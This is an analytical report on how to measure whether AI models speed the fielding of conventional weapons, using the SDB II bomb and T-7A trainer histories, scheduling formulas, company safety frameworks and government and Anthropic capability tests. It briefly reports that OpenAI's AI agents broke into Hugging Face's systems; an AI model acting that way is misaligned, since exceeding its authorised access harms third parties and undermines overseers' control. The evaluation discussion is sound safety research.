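# Measuring how much AI speeds the fielding of weapons, not only their design

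## The stages between a weapon design and a fielded weapon

A dangerous-capability assessment tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could materially help someone cause serious harm. The companies that build the most capable models run these assessments, often before release, and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists the usual subjects as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyber attacks, and AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

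These tests measure uplift, the change in what a person or organisation achieves with an AI model, compared with the other tools they already have. Suppose an engineer needs ten days to write the flight software for a survey drone with her textbooks, search engine and simulation tools, and nine days if she also uses the model. The uplift is one day, however fluent the model's answers are. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that the comparison has to start from a particular actor, because a novice, a laboratory and a state have very different resources. Those resources (people, money, materials, facilities and authority) make up the actor baseline.

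For weapons, the amount of uplift also depends on which part of the process one measures. Design uplift is uplift on producing a design (drawings, simulations, specifications or code). Fielding uplift is uplift on the whole process of getting weapons to users, and it appears as earlier, more numerous or more reliable weapons in their hands. Design uplift is much easier to test, since a model can do a design task on a computer in an afternoon. Whether it predicts fielding uplift depends on how much of the process design takes up and on which stage is the binding constraint, meaning the stage or resource whose easing would shorten the whole process most.

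### One guided bomb, from requirement to squadron

The Small Diameter Bomb Increment II, or SDB II, is a guided bomb that Raytheon makes for the US Air Force and Navy. It is a fairly ordinary weapon, and its history is public because Congress requires regular reports on costly programmes. Like that of most factory-made weapons, its path from design to fielding has eight stages.

| Stage | Who does the work | What must exist before the next stage can start |
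|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Military staff who speak for the users | An approved statement of what the weapon must do, and a budget |
| Design | The contractor's engineers | Drawings, specifications and code complete enough to build from |
| Prototype | The contractor's engineers and technicians | Hardware that works outside a simulation |
| Systems integration | The contractor, with the makers of the aircraft, racks and data links | Separate hardware and software that work together as one weapon |
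| Testing | Contractor and government test teams, then ordinary crews | Evidence that the weapon meets the requirement |
| Manufacturing engineering | Production engineers and suppliers | A process that makes acceptable units repeatedly |
| Production | The factory workforce and suppliers | Enough acceptable units to equip a force |
| Training and delivery | The units that will use the weapon, with their instructors and maintainers | (End of the path) |

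In July 2009 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a committee of senior officers, approved the requirements document for SDB II, according to the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2022). The Pentagon's acquisition executive authorised full development in August 2010. The critical design review, at which officials check that the detailed design is ready to build and test, followed five months later, in January 2011. Those five months understate the design time, because the official history starts with the requirement and omits any earlier design work by contractors. The first guided test flight took place in July 2012.

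Testing took much longer. Engineers spent more than 18 months and 2,190 test hours finding failures, correcting the causes and testing again. By December 2014 the bomb averaged 253 hours between failures, against a requirement of 250. In April 2015 DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational test and evaluation, approved the plan for the next round of tests. In June the acquisition executive allowed low-rate initial production, in which a factory makes small batches to prove its process, and the Air Force ordered its first 144 bombs.

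The stages in the table overlap. Raytheon was already building bombs for the Air Force while developmental testing continued until May 2018 and operational testing, in which military crews use the weapon under realistic conditions, continued until December 2019. Air Combat Command, which trains and equips the Air Force's fighter units, authorised the bomb for the F-15E fighter in September 2020 and declared it operational on that aircraft in September 2022.

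The bomb also had to be integrated separately with each type of aircraft that carries it, because each has its own software. DOT&E's fiscal year 2024 entry, *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II (SDB II)*, attributes slow progress to the availability of test ranges, mission planning, and poor compatibility between the weapon's software and the aircraft's. That year there were two successful operational tests on the Navy's F/A-18E/F and none on the F-35. The Navy declared initial operational capability on the F/A-18E/F in early 2026, after what *Navy declares initial operational capability for SDB II on Super Hornet* (Cosgrove, 2026) describes as a first, limited operational use in 2025.

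A supplier's shortage of materials during the COVID pandemic also delayed one batch, and the available budget kept three successive batches at the minimum needed to sustain a production line. By the time of the Department of Defense's report, Raytheon had delivered 3,039 of the 26,610 bombs that the services then planned to buy.

SDB II took 145 months from the start of development in August 2010 to its first operational declaration, which is not unusual for a large American programme. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that 43 major programmes had taken an average of 132 months from programme start to initial capability. Another 17 that had not yet reached that stage expected to take 149 months on average. These are the Pentagon's costliest programmes and follow its slowest procedures,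 and a cheap weapon in a country at war may take a small fraction of the time. GAO attributes much of the delay to a linear approach in which officials fix the requirements years ahead and developers build hardware and software separately. The leading commercial firms it studied instead repeat short cycles of design, testing and production, and deliver a basic product first. Those firms still have to do the work in the table, but they do it in smaller pieces, several times over.

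### Where "design finished" and "fielded" fall

Officials use several terms for the final stage. According to GAO, initial operational capability usually means that the weapon is available in its minimum usefully deployable form, with some units having received it and able to operate and maintain it. "Fielding" is a looser term. DOT&E dates the fielding of SDB II on the F-15E to fiscal year 2020, about two years before Air Combat Command declared initial operational capability. Measuring uplift requires a stricter definition of fielding, namely the delivery of a working weapon to trained users in militarily useful numbers. The closest official date to that is initial operational capability.

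Production alone does not meet the definition of fielding. The US Army spent seven years on IVAS, an augmented-reality headset for infantry, and the programme built almost 10,000 headsets. Soldiers found them hard to wear and no better than the equipment they already had, and GAO reports that the units will stay in storage.

Engineers and officials also grade progress on the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale, which has nine steps of technical maturity. At TRL 1, researchers have observed a basic principle. At TRL 6, a prototype works in a demanding laboratory or a simulated setting, and at TRL 7 it works in a real setting, such as an aircraft in flight. At TRL 8, the finished system has passed its tests, and at TRL 9 it has worked under mission conditions, which can include those of operational tests. GAO generally treats a technology as mature from TRL 7.

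The technology readiness level (TRL) scale has no separate step for a finished set of drawings, because levels from TRL 3 upwards require laboratory results or hardware. A complete weapon design that existed only as files and simulations would be at about TRL 2, which is roughly as far as an AI model working alone on a computer could take it, even with a perfect score on a design test. The design would reach TRL 3 once experiments had confirmed its separate elements. A fielded weapon is at TRL 8 or 9, but a weapon with only a dozen copies might be too, because the scale does not measure how many units exist.

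The Manufacturing Readiness Level (MRL) scale has ten steps and grades how ready a design is for production at rate. The Department of Defense's *Manufacturing Readiness Level Definitions* describes detailed design as still under way at MRL 7 and "essentially complete" only at MRL 8, when a pilot line has proven the process and low-rate production can begin. At MRL 9 the factory has achieved low-rate production, and at MRL 10 full-rate production. By this measure the design of SDB II was finished around June 2015, when production began, after more than four years of prototypes and tests that followed the drawings passing review in January 2011. The top of the scale comes after fielding. SDB II has been in service since 2022, and its managers hope to reach full-rate production in fiscal year 2027.

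The Department of Defense cautions that MRL numbers are a "non-linear ordinal scale", so they rank the levels without measuring the distance between them. The same is true of TRLs. If a study found that an AI model helped a team climb two levels, nobody could convert that into months without knowing which two levels and what the team would have had to buy, build or wait for.

The systems engineering V is a diagram that pairs each design step with the integration or test step that later checks it. The left arm runs down from the requirement, through the design of the whole weapon, to the design of single parts, which are made at the bottom. The right arm runs up through tests of parts, assembled subsystems and the whole weapon, until users test it against the original requirement. For example, the SDB II bomb was required to withstand at least fifty catapult launches and forty-nine arrested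 landings on an aircraft carrier. That requirement belongs at the top left of the V. The matching test result, at the top right, was still missing from the report for 2022 because operational testing on the F-35C, the carrier version of the fighter, had not finished. When the design is finished, the weapon is still at the bottom of the left arm, and it is fielded only after the top of the right arm, once crews have trained and the bombs have arrived.

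### What a test of design skill can get wrong

If an assessment finds that a model designs guided weapons as well as an experienced engineer, that result can easily overstate how much the model would speed fielding for a state that already employs such engineers. The recorded delays to SDB II after its design review came from test ranges, aircraft software, parts and budgets, so faster design work would not have made a test range available or got a budget approved.

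A test confined to design can also miss help that matters. Some of what slowed SDB II was other knowledge work, such as dealing with mismatched software on two machines, planning missions, and finding new suppliers when old parts ran out. A model that is mediocre at designing a weapon might be good at tracing an interface fault or choosing the most informative trial. It would score low on a design test and be treated as low-risk. This is only a possibility, because neither GAO nor DOT&E tried to estimate how much of the delay a better tool could have removed.

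Researchers in biology have measured how AI affects both planning and laboratory work. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also describes a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work. Those models are now well behind the best, and a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, so the result does not prove that models are no help in the laboratory. Still, the first result alone would have suggested a considerably larger effect there.

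Design is not always a minor stage, however. The US Navy cut its Constellation-class frigate programme from 20 ships to two in November 2025 after years of design instability, and better design work might have saved it. Engineers also return to design long after the formal review. SDB II needed new electronics when the original ones became obsolete, and programme officials told GAO that integrating them poses a high risk to the future production schedule. Design skill therefore helps at several points on the path. An assessment that asks a model to design a weapon from scratch will miss most of them, because later design problems start from an existing weapon, a failed test or a part that is no longer sold.

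Time is also only one of the outcomes that matter. Fielding a first squadron earlier means less if the factory then makes only a few hundred bombs a year, so quantity needs its own measure. Reliability does too, because an actor can often have a weapon sooner by accepting one that fails more often, and a study that measured only dates would record that trade as a gain. CSIS's test for a significantly dangerous capability covers speed, scale, reliability and concealment, as well as whether the model expands who can achieve the harmful outcome. This last effect is the hardest to measure in months, because a group that would never have finished a working weapon without the model has no completion date to compare with. The useful figure in that case is the number of such groups.

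## How faster design changes the time to field a weapon

A tool that speeds up only design can shorten the time needed to field a weapon by at most the time that design used to take. However well the tool scores on a design test, it cannot bring the fielding date forward by more than that. This simple calculation needs some corrections, because engineers usually revise a design after handing it on.

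### When only design speeds up

Suppose the whole path from requirement to fielding takes a time T, and design takes a share p of it. Everything else takes (1 − p)T. If a model lets the team design s times faster, design now takes pT/s and the other stages take as long as before, so the new total is (1 − p)T + pT/s. Dividing the old total by the new one cancels T and leaves S, the speed-up of the whole path:

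S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. As s grows, p/s approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), which is the upper limit on S however fast design becomes.

Two invented projects show how much p matters. The first is a state programme that takes 120 months, a little under the 132-month average that GAO found for major American programmes. It spends 18 of those months on design, so p is 0.15. If design becomes ten times faster, S = 1/(0.85 + 0.015), or about 1.16. The second is a small project that spends nine of its 18 months on design, so p is 0.5. The same tenfold speedup in design gives S = 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8.

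| Design speed-up (invented examples) | State programme, 120 months | Small project, 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 111 months (S = 1.08) | 13.5 months (S = 1.33) |
| 10 times | 103.8 months (S = 1.16) | 9.9 months (S = 1.82) |
| Instant design | 102 months (S = 1.18) | 9 months (S = 2) |

In the state programme, doubling the speed of design saves nine months, and going from twice to ten times as fast saves about seven more. Even instant design would save less than two months beyond that. Once a model has made design several times faster, an analyst learns almost nothing new about that programme's fielding date from a higher score on a design test.

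The small project also speeds up by a much larger ratio than the state programme, but it saves only eight months, while the state programme saves 16. A government estimating when a rival's new missile will arrive needs to know the number of months saved. For a project that has to finish before its money runs out, the ratio may be the better guide. For a software-only weapon, p can be close to 1, so the whole path can speed up almost as much as design does.

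The formula is difficult to use because p depends on when design is taken to have started. For SDB II, the guided bomb in the previous section, the official dates give design five months out of 145, which makes p about 0.03 and caps the gain from instant design at a factor of 1.04. If, hypothetically, the contractors had already done two years of design before the official start, adding those years to both the design time and the total would raise p to 0.17 and the cap to 1.21.

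The end of design is just as hard to date. The US Air Force is converting two Boeing 747s into presidential aircraft, and GAO reports that the programme completed its final configuration design in October 2025, about six years after its critical design review. Treating the review as the end of design would leave out most of the design time and wrongly suggest that faster design could not have helped much.

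The total, T, is uncertain too. GAO's latest average for the expected time from programme start to initial capability is just over 12 years, longer than last year's. It leaves out six programmes that have yet to set a new date, most of them because of extensive delays. In eight others, the tests or production decisions before initial capability slipped by more than the official date did over the past year, and GAO expects further delays. The true average is therefore probably longer. If the extra time goes on testing and production, p is smaller than the published dates imply. However, GAO does not break its averages down by stage, so they are not enough to calculate p for American weapons in general.

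### Work that goes on in parallel

The formula assumes that each stage starts when the previous one ends. In real projects the stages overlap, and the finish date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before it. Speeding up a task outside that chain does not make the project finish sooner.

In another invented example, a team is developing a survey drone. Designing the airframe takes six months. The team orders an engine on the first day, and the supplier delivers it ten months later. Assembly and flight trials need both the airframe and the engine and take four months, so the project takes 14 months. Tenfold faster design would leave that total unchanged, because the team would finish the airframe drawings in under three weeks and then wait for the engine. The formula, which counts design as six of the 14 months, wrongly predicts a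 total of 8.6 months.

If the supplier cuts delivery to three months, the critical path runs through airframe design instead. The project then takes ten months, and tenfold faster design cuts that to seven. So the same model saves the team no time before the supplier improves and three months afterwards. An estimate of uplift made against one set of suppliers can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

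Claims about design tools usually leave out whether design was holding up the weapon. ChatBearing is a Chinese system that combines large language models with engineering tools to design rolling bearings, the parts that let a shaft turn with little friction. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *AI is massively increasing China's new weapon development speed*, a summary from a Mexican university, describes it as able to design bearings autonomously. Researchers at Chongqing University published the work in *Acta Armamentarii*, a Chinese journal of defence engineering. The headline makes a claim about weapons, but the system speeds up the design of one component. The claim would need evidence that weapon programmes were waiting for bearing designs. If bearing design took two months of the critical path in a 120-month programme (both figures are invented), doing it instantly would give a speed-up of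 1.02. If it ran alongside longer work, doing it instantly would save no time. Either way, someone would still have to make the bearings and run them until they wore out.

A better tool for designing bearings could matter more in a programme whose bearings kept failing, since each failure would send the engineers back to the design.

### How many times round

That kind of return to design is the formula's largest omission. Engineers design something, build it, test it, find out what is wrong and go round again. If a project needs n cycles, and each takes d months of design, b of building and t of testing, the total is

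T = n × (d/s + b + t)

Suppose a project needs five cycles, each with three months of design, two of building and four of testing, for a total of 45 months. If design were ten times faster, the project would take 31.5 months. If design stayed at its old speed but the team got the product right in three cycles, it would take 27. In this invented case, cutting two cycles saves more time than designing ten times faster. Doing both would shorten the project to about 19 months.

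A faster design tool could also raise the number of cycles if its designs contained errors that only a physical test could reveal. At 6.3 months each, seven cycles would take 44 months, which uses up nearly all the time saved, and eight would take 50, which is longer than without the tool.

Zhang Xianzhe, a leading engineer at the Chengdu institute that develops China's J-20 stealth fighter, has warned that AI-generated content can contradict basic physics, and that unchecked AI data can build critical defects into a combat aircraft at the design stage. RBC-Ukraine's *Вигадує характеристики та зброю* describes his paper, relaying the South China Morning Post. His concern is partly with the information that designers start from, such as the coverage and frequencies of an enemy's radars. An aircraft designed around an error there could pass every test against its specification, because the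 specification itself would be wrong. Zhang doesn't count the extra cycles such errors cause, so his paper doesn't show how often they happen.

The case for fewer cycles rests on simulation. In GovExec's *The right roadmap to defense innovation in space*, an academic who develops "Physics AI" (models trained on simulations and experiments to predict how physical systems behave) argues that simulations that used to take six to eight hours can now run in about a second, a speed-up of more than 20,000 times for the calculation. He expects engineers to benefit by testing thousands of ideas instead of a handful and dropping the bad ones early, which would reduce n as well as d in the second formula. This is a reasonable expectation for products that resemble earlier ones, because the models have data to learn from. He gives no figures for a programme that needed fewer physical tests as a result,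 and he has a stake in the method.

A team can also use faster design to compare many versions in the same time and choose one that is easier to build and test. Neither formula accounts for this. In the 120-month state programme, suppose the engineers still spend 18 months on design but find a version that takes a fifth less time in every later stage. The later stages fall from 102 months to 81.6, for a total of 99.6 months, compared with 103.8 months if they designed ten times faster and changed nothing else. A study that timed only the design stage would record no uplift.

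The small project, by contrast, takes less time if the design is finished early. It would then take 9.9 months in total, compared with 16.2 months if it kept the full nine months of design to save a fifth of the other nine.

### The T-7A, designed quickly and fielded late

The US Air Force's T-7A Red Hawk is a two-seat jet for training fighter pilots. It is not a weapon, but the Air Force buys it under the same rules as its weapons, and speed of design was one of its selling points. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Air Force and Boeing officials at first promoted it as a pioneer of digital design, in which engineers work from shared computer models instead of separate drawings and documents, and boasted of how quickly it had progressed. Boeing did most of this work before today's AI models existed, so the T-7A is evidence about fast design in general, not about AI.

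Boeing built two prototypes of its pilot trainer before it had a contract. They first flew in late 2016, and the Air Force signed the development contract in September 2018, according to GAO's *Advanced Pilot Trainer* (2023). Some of the design effort went into a later stage, by making the aircraft easier to build. Suppliers deliver parts with the fastener holes already drilled, so workers do not have to drill tens of thousands of them by hand. Boeing told GAO that this cut assembly hours on the test aircraft by 80%, and estimated that it would cut drilling mistakes and related defects by about 98%.

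The planned dates nevertheless kept moving.

| Milestone | 2010 estimate | 2018 baseline | January 2023 schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to start low-rate production | September 2016 | December 2023 | February 2025 |
| Decision to start full-rate production | September 2017 | September 2025 | January 2027 |
| Initial operational capability | July 2017 | March 2026 | January 2027 |

Air Force decisions about funding and priorities, not engineering, caused much of the gap between the 2010 and 2018 columns by delaying the contract. The 2018 baseline is therefore the fairer starting point. It allowed 90 months from the contract to initial capability for an aircraft that was already flying. About two years of that were for detailed design, up to a critical design review planned for September 2020, and the remaining five and a half years were for other work. By January 2023 the schedule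 had grown to 100 months.

The schedule has since slipped again. In its 2026 assessment, GAO put the planned low-rate production decision at April 2026 and the end of operational testing of the initial capabilities at April 2028, 15 months after the 2023 schedule's date for initial capability itself. DOT&E reports that the programme office plans to start operational testing only in fiscal year 2027.

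The T-7A's escape system shows where the time went. When a pilot ejects, an explosive cord shatters the canopy and a rocket-powered seat carries the pilot out. In tests before February 2023, the blast raised the cockpit pressure enough to cause concussion in more than 20% of ejections. The Air Force's limit is 5%. Air Force engineers and independent experts told GAO they expected a series of relatively minor design changes to solve the problem, yet more than 15 months passed between one test and the next. In that time the Air Force had to get the results, analyse them with Boeing, persuade Boeing to make the changes and test again, and the two sides disagreed over how to apply the injury standard. Drawing the new part can only have taken a small fraction of each cycle.

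Other delays had similar causes. Between October 2019 and February 2023, Boeing flew 42% of its 794 planned test flights because of weather, maintenance and operational problems, and it kept one prototype flying with parts taken from the other. Boeing expected to finish the flight control software by mid-2023, but Air Force experts expected it to need five or six more versions, each taking about six months, as harder flight tests exposed new faults. One of the programme's engineers told GAO that neither wind tunnels nor computer models predict well how an aircraft will handle when its nose is pitched up steeply against the airflow.

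Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, told Defense One (2023) and other reporters that digital engineering was efficient but did not help with a design unlike any the engineers had done before. "You end up having to do testing just as we always had," he said.

The Air Force has tried to recover time by overlapping stages. Boeing began making production parts in March 2022, before the Air Force had ordered any production aircraft. The 2026 plan was to approve low-rate production before the escape system was fully qualified and with most developmental testing unfinished. Some of that testing would finish as late as 2029. Overlap shortens the schedule if the tests go well, but if they don't, Boeing has to alter aircraft it has already built. GAO has found over several decades that heavy overlap leads to delays and higher costs. The programme office replied that it was buying in phases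 with decision points between them, that it saw a low risk of hardware redesign, and that it had to weigh any risk against continuing to fly the 60-year-old T-38.

The T-7A is only one aircraft, and it might have been even later with older methods, so its delays don't show that fast design is worth little. GAO also notes that the programme does not plan a digital twin, a virtual copy kept up to date with data from the real aircraft, which might have caught some problems sooner. The Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which is meant to fly faster and farther than today's Black Hawk helicopters, makes more use of digital engineering. Its programme office received two virtual prototypes in July 2025, expects the first physical one to reach the test facility in early 2027, and plans a first flight in early 2028. The Army has picked out this programme as a pioneer of digital engineering,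 yet its schedule leaves about two and a half years between the virtual prototypes and the first flight of a real aircraft.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

No study has yet measured how much an AI speed-up in weapon design shortens the time to field a weapon. Researchers have measured something similar in software, where AI tools spread earlier and records are plentiful. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while releases of finished software rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match.

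The first formula gives a rough estimate of coding's share of the work behind a release. If coding became 2.8 times faster and releases came out 1.3 times faster, that share would be about 36%. It could be larger, because the 180% increase in coding is an upper figure. The volume of code is also a poor measure of speed, since some of the extra code may have been worth less than the code people wrote before. The calculation still gives a useful sense of scale, because even in software, most of the gain at the step where AI helped most did not carry over to the next step.

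Sometimes AI does not speed up even the step it is used for. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews trials in software and medicine, including one in which 16 experienced programmers carried out 246 tasks on large projects they knew well. They expected AI tools to cut their time by 24%, but the tools increased it by 19%. Afterwards they still believed they had been faster. In another trial, programmers writing a small, self-contained program finished 56% faster with an AI assistant. Current tools are much better than those in the trials, so the slowdown may well have gone. The difference between the two tasks is more likely to last, and it matters because design tests tend to resemble the small program more than the large, long-running project.

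Lobentanzer attributes a good part of the shortfall to the time people spend reviewing and repairing what the AI produced, which forecasts seldom allow for. Time saved on one task can also reappear elsewhere. In one American health system, doctors using an AI note-taker spent 4.5 minutes per patient on records, down from 5.3, but they spent more time on records after hours.

The gain from AI probably also shrinks between design and fielding for weapons, as it did between coding and releases for software, and hardware should lose more of it. A software team can build and test a new version in minutes at almost no cost, whereas a missile team has to buy materials, make parts and book a range. Checking is also slower when it requires a physical trial. The weak response of downloads is a poorer guide to weapons. Users have limited time for new apps, so extra releases may have found no audience,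 but an air force that has ordered 300 trainer aircraft is already waiting for them. If faster design did produce finished weapons sooner, lack of demand would be less likely to waste the gain. The software figures should not be used in a hardware forecast without adjustment.

### If AI speeds up every stage

All of the arithmetic so far keeps the other stages at their old speed. Many people who expect fast military progress from AI reject that assumption. In their view a sufficiently capable system would plan the tests, find the suppliers, run the factory and write the paperwork as well as produce the drawings. The formula extends easily to this case. If stage 1 takes a share p₁ of the time and speeds up s₁ times, and so on for each stage, then

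S = 1 / (p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + …)

If every stage goes ten times faster, so does the whole path. Moderate gains outside design matter more than large ones inside it. In the invented 120-month programme, making design ten times faster and everything else twice as fast cuts the total to 52.8 months, a speed-up of 2.3. But any stage that can't be shortened sets a minimum for the total. If 24 of the original 120 months are trials that nobody can shorten, the total is 64.8 months, and the programme can never take less than two years.

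Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that AI as capable as people could change the pace of military innovation from decades to weeks. He expects laboratories, production lines and test ranges to become the scarce resource once intelligence is plentiful, because such a system could not by itself assemble parts or measure real conditions. He therefore wants the United States to build flexible factories and more test capacity now. His estimate of weeks depends on that investment, so the essay does not support the idea that a better model alone would be enough.

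The T-7A gives those who are optimistic that AI will speed fielding a stronger argument than the ones they usually make. The Air Force planned to test the escape system every three months, but the last gap between tests had been more than 15 months. It wanted at least seven more tests, which would take under two years at three-month intervals and almost nine years at 15-month intervals. Most of the difference was time spent on analysis, negotiation and redesign rather than physical work. A capable model could plausibly do the analysis in days, but it could not have settled the dispute between Boeing and the Air Force over the injury standard, which depended on who had the authority to decide and who would pay.

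Evidence that AI is already shortening several stages together is thin. ITBear's *AI赋能科研新突破* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, reports that a research institute in Beijing used AI to make its calculations about a thousand times more efficient, and cut the time from an idea for a rocket engine to a physical check of it to two weeks. If that is right, it covers building and testing as well as design, which makes it more relevant than ChatBearing. The report does not give the earlier duration, so the speed-up of the whole cycle is unknown, and much work remains between one physical check of an engine and a rocket that troops can use. ITBear's *卡内基梅隆大学跨界创新* (2026), from the same site, reports that AI led the whole process of designing and making a rocket at Carnegie Mellon University, through to a successful test flight. That flight would show that AI can take part in every stage from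 design to test flight, but not that the stages took less time than a good student team needs, and it would not cover production in quantity.

Better evidence would be a set of similar projects, some with the models and some without, with dates for every stage up to delivery. Faster design alone could never bring the invented state programme's total time below 102 months, so if a programme like it fielded an equally reliable weapon in 80 months, other stages must have become shorter. The comparison has to hold the rules constant, because a government that dropped half its reviews would field weapons sooner even without AI.

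Waiting for complete programmes would take a decade, but researchers can measure the time between a failed test and the next attempt much sooner, along with the number of times a team has to redesign. If AI is speeding up every stage, both should fall in programmes that use it heavily. If it has sped up only design, drawings will arrive earlier but the gaps between tests will stay about the same.

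## What current assessments of AI models measure

The companies that build the most capable AI models decide what to assess mainly through their safety frameworks, public documents that describe how each company will manage catastrophic risks from its models. These frameworks typically set capability thresholds. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes its thresholds as "if-then" commitments. If a model passes a threshold, for example by knowing enough biology to help someone create a dangerous weapon, Anthropic must add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Companies can also test for dangers that have no threshold, but their frameworks do not commit them to act on the results.

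### Which weapons have a threshold

The current thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.3, May 2026) concern novel chemical and biological weapons and AI research and development, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The log has no entry on conventional weapons, which are all weapons other than chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) ones, from rifles to guided missiles. The entry closest to a state weapons programme is from March 2025, when Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop CBRN weapons. Anthropic has since rewritten the whole policy.

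In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold for AI research refers to a doubling of the rate at which AI improves, not of researchers' productivity. Fielding uplift differs from design uplift in much the same way.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. OpenAI also lists research categories, which could pose severe risks but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. These include nuclear and radiological capabilities and several concerns about models escaping human control. Neither list includes conventional weapons. The categories may change because OpenAI is reportedly revising the framework after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after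 the Hugging Face breach*).

Other companies follow a similar pattern. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks tended to focus on predefined categories, such as CBRN weapons and cyber attacks, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already listed. There may be exceptions, and some companies have revised their frameworks since, but the finding suggests that a new subject gets a threshold only when someone at the company decides to add one.

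The law gives companies little reason to assess how their models affect conventional weapons. In the European Union, a developer of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to match the code and a new Californian law. It covers cyber attacks, CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, but not conventional weapons. This is only indirect evidence of what the EU code requires, because the framework is one company's account of its duties under both sets of rules. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but a company does not violate its framework by failing to assess conventional weapons if it never promised to do so.

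There is a reasonable case for leaving conventional weapons out of the frameworks. The frameworks deal with catastrophes, some of them irreversible or global, and one more drone or missile does not amount to one. States also buy conventional weapons openly and lawfully, so a threshold would have to separate worrying help from ordinary defence work. The case is weaker if AI lets a state field thousands of weapons years sooner, which could change the balance of power even if none of the weapons is new.

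OpenAI has itself treated that possibility as an open question. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed national security leaders and listed the most important technical uncertainties, including when and how AI will speed up science and technology with significant military uses. In one of their scenarios, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, and submarines may become much easier to find. The scenario is about scientific knowledge, and a rival would still have to build the sensors, place them at sea and train people to use them. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, similarly thought that AI's effect on the military would depend mainly on how well the military absorbed it.

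### What the US government tests

The US government's main AI testing body began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists "conventional military capabilities" among the taskforce's subjects, along with nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

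The taskforce's members would be well placed to judge AI's help with a weapons programme. They include the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security, and more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. The centre has a narrower remit, as NIST asks it to focus its unclassified evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave room for other subjects, and the taskforce may cover conventional weapons in classified work.

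Outsiders cannot easily check whether it does. The taskforce has not disclosed which benchmarks it uses. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and its agreements with developers allowed testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. One of the centre's published evaluations, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with its British counterpart, covers a Chinese model's skill at cyber attacks.

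By November 2026 the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The lack of published tests on conventional weapons is therefore weak evidence that nobody in government has run them. The government's other recent initiative, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, sets up a classified process for measuring only models' cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

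The centre's partner Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem in October. Its 600 questions cover subjects with both harmless and harmful uses. One of its makers told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that they wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a language model. The published scores, however, are for models answering on their own. Models got about 50% of the questions right on average, and the best got about 67%. The scores do not include how many questions a novice could answer correctly with a search engine and a textbook, so they cannot show how much a model would add.

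### Anthropic's simulated drone tests

There is little public evidence on AI and conventional weapons. Some of it comes from *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, which Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a group that studies dangerous capabilities, published on 10 September 2026. The team ran three tests in which a model wrote flight software for a simulated drone. It also tested finding and identifying people from online data, which is intelligence work and does not involve building a weapon.

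In the drone tests, the model works alone in an isolated computer environment (a sandbox) with no internet access. It receives a written brief, basic programming tools and a simulated small quadcopter that has to cope with wind and imperfect sensors. It writes the software and launches the drone, then receives the outcome with the flight data and camera images that a human engineer would collect. It can change the software before the next launch. Each trial allows 12 launches, or 15 in one of the tests, and each model gets between five and ten trials in every setting. Details of the scene change at random between launches so that a model cannot memorise a solution, but every model faces the same set of scenes.

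The team compared four of Anthropic's own models, Opus 5, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. All five ran with high reasoning settings. The drone tests included no models from OpenAI or Google, so the results do not rank the whole industry.

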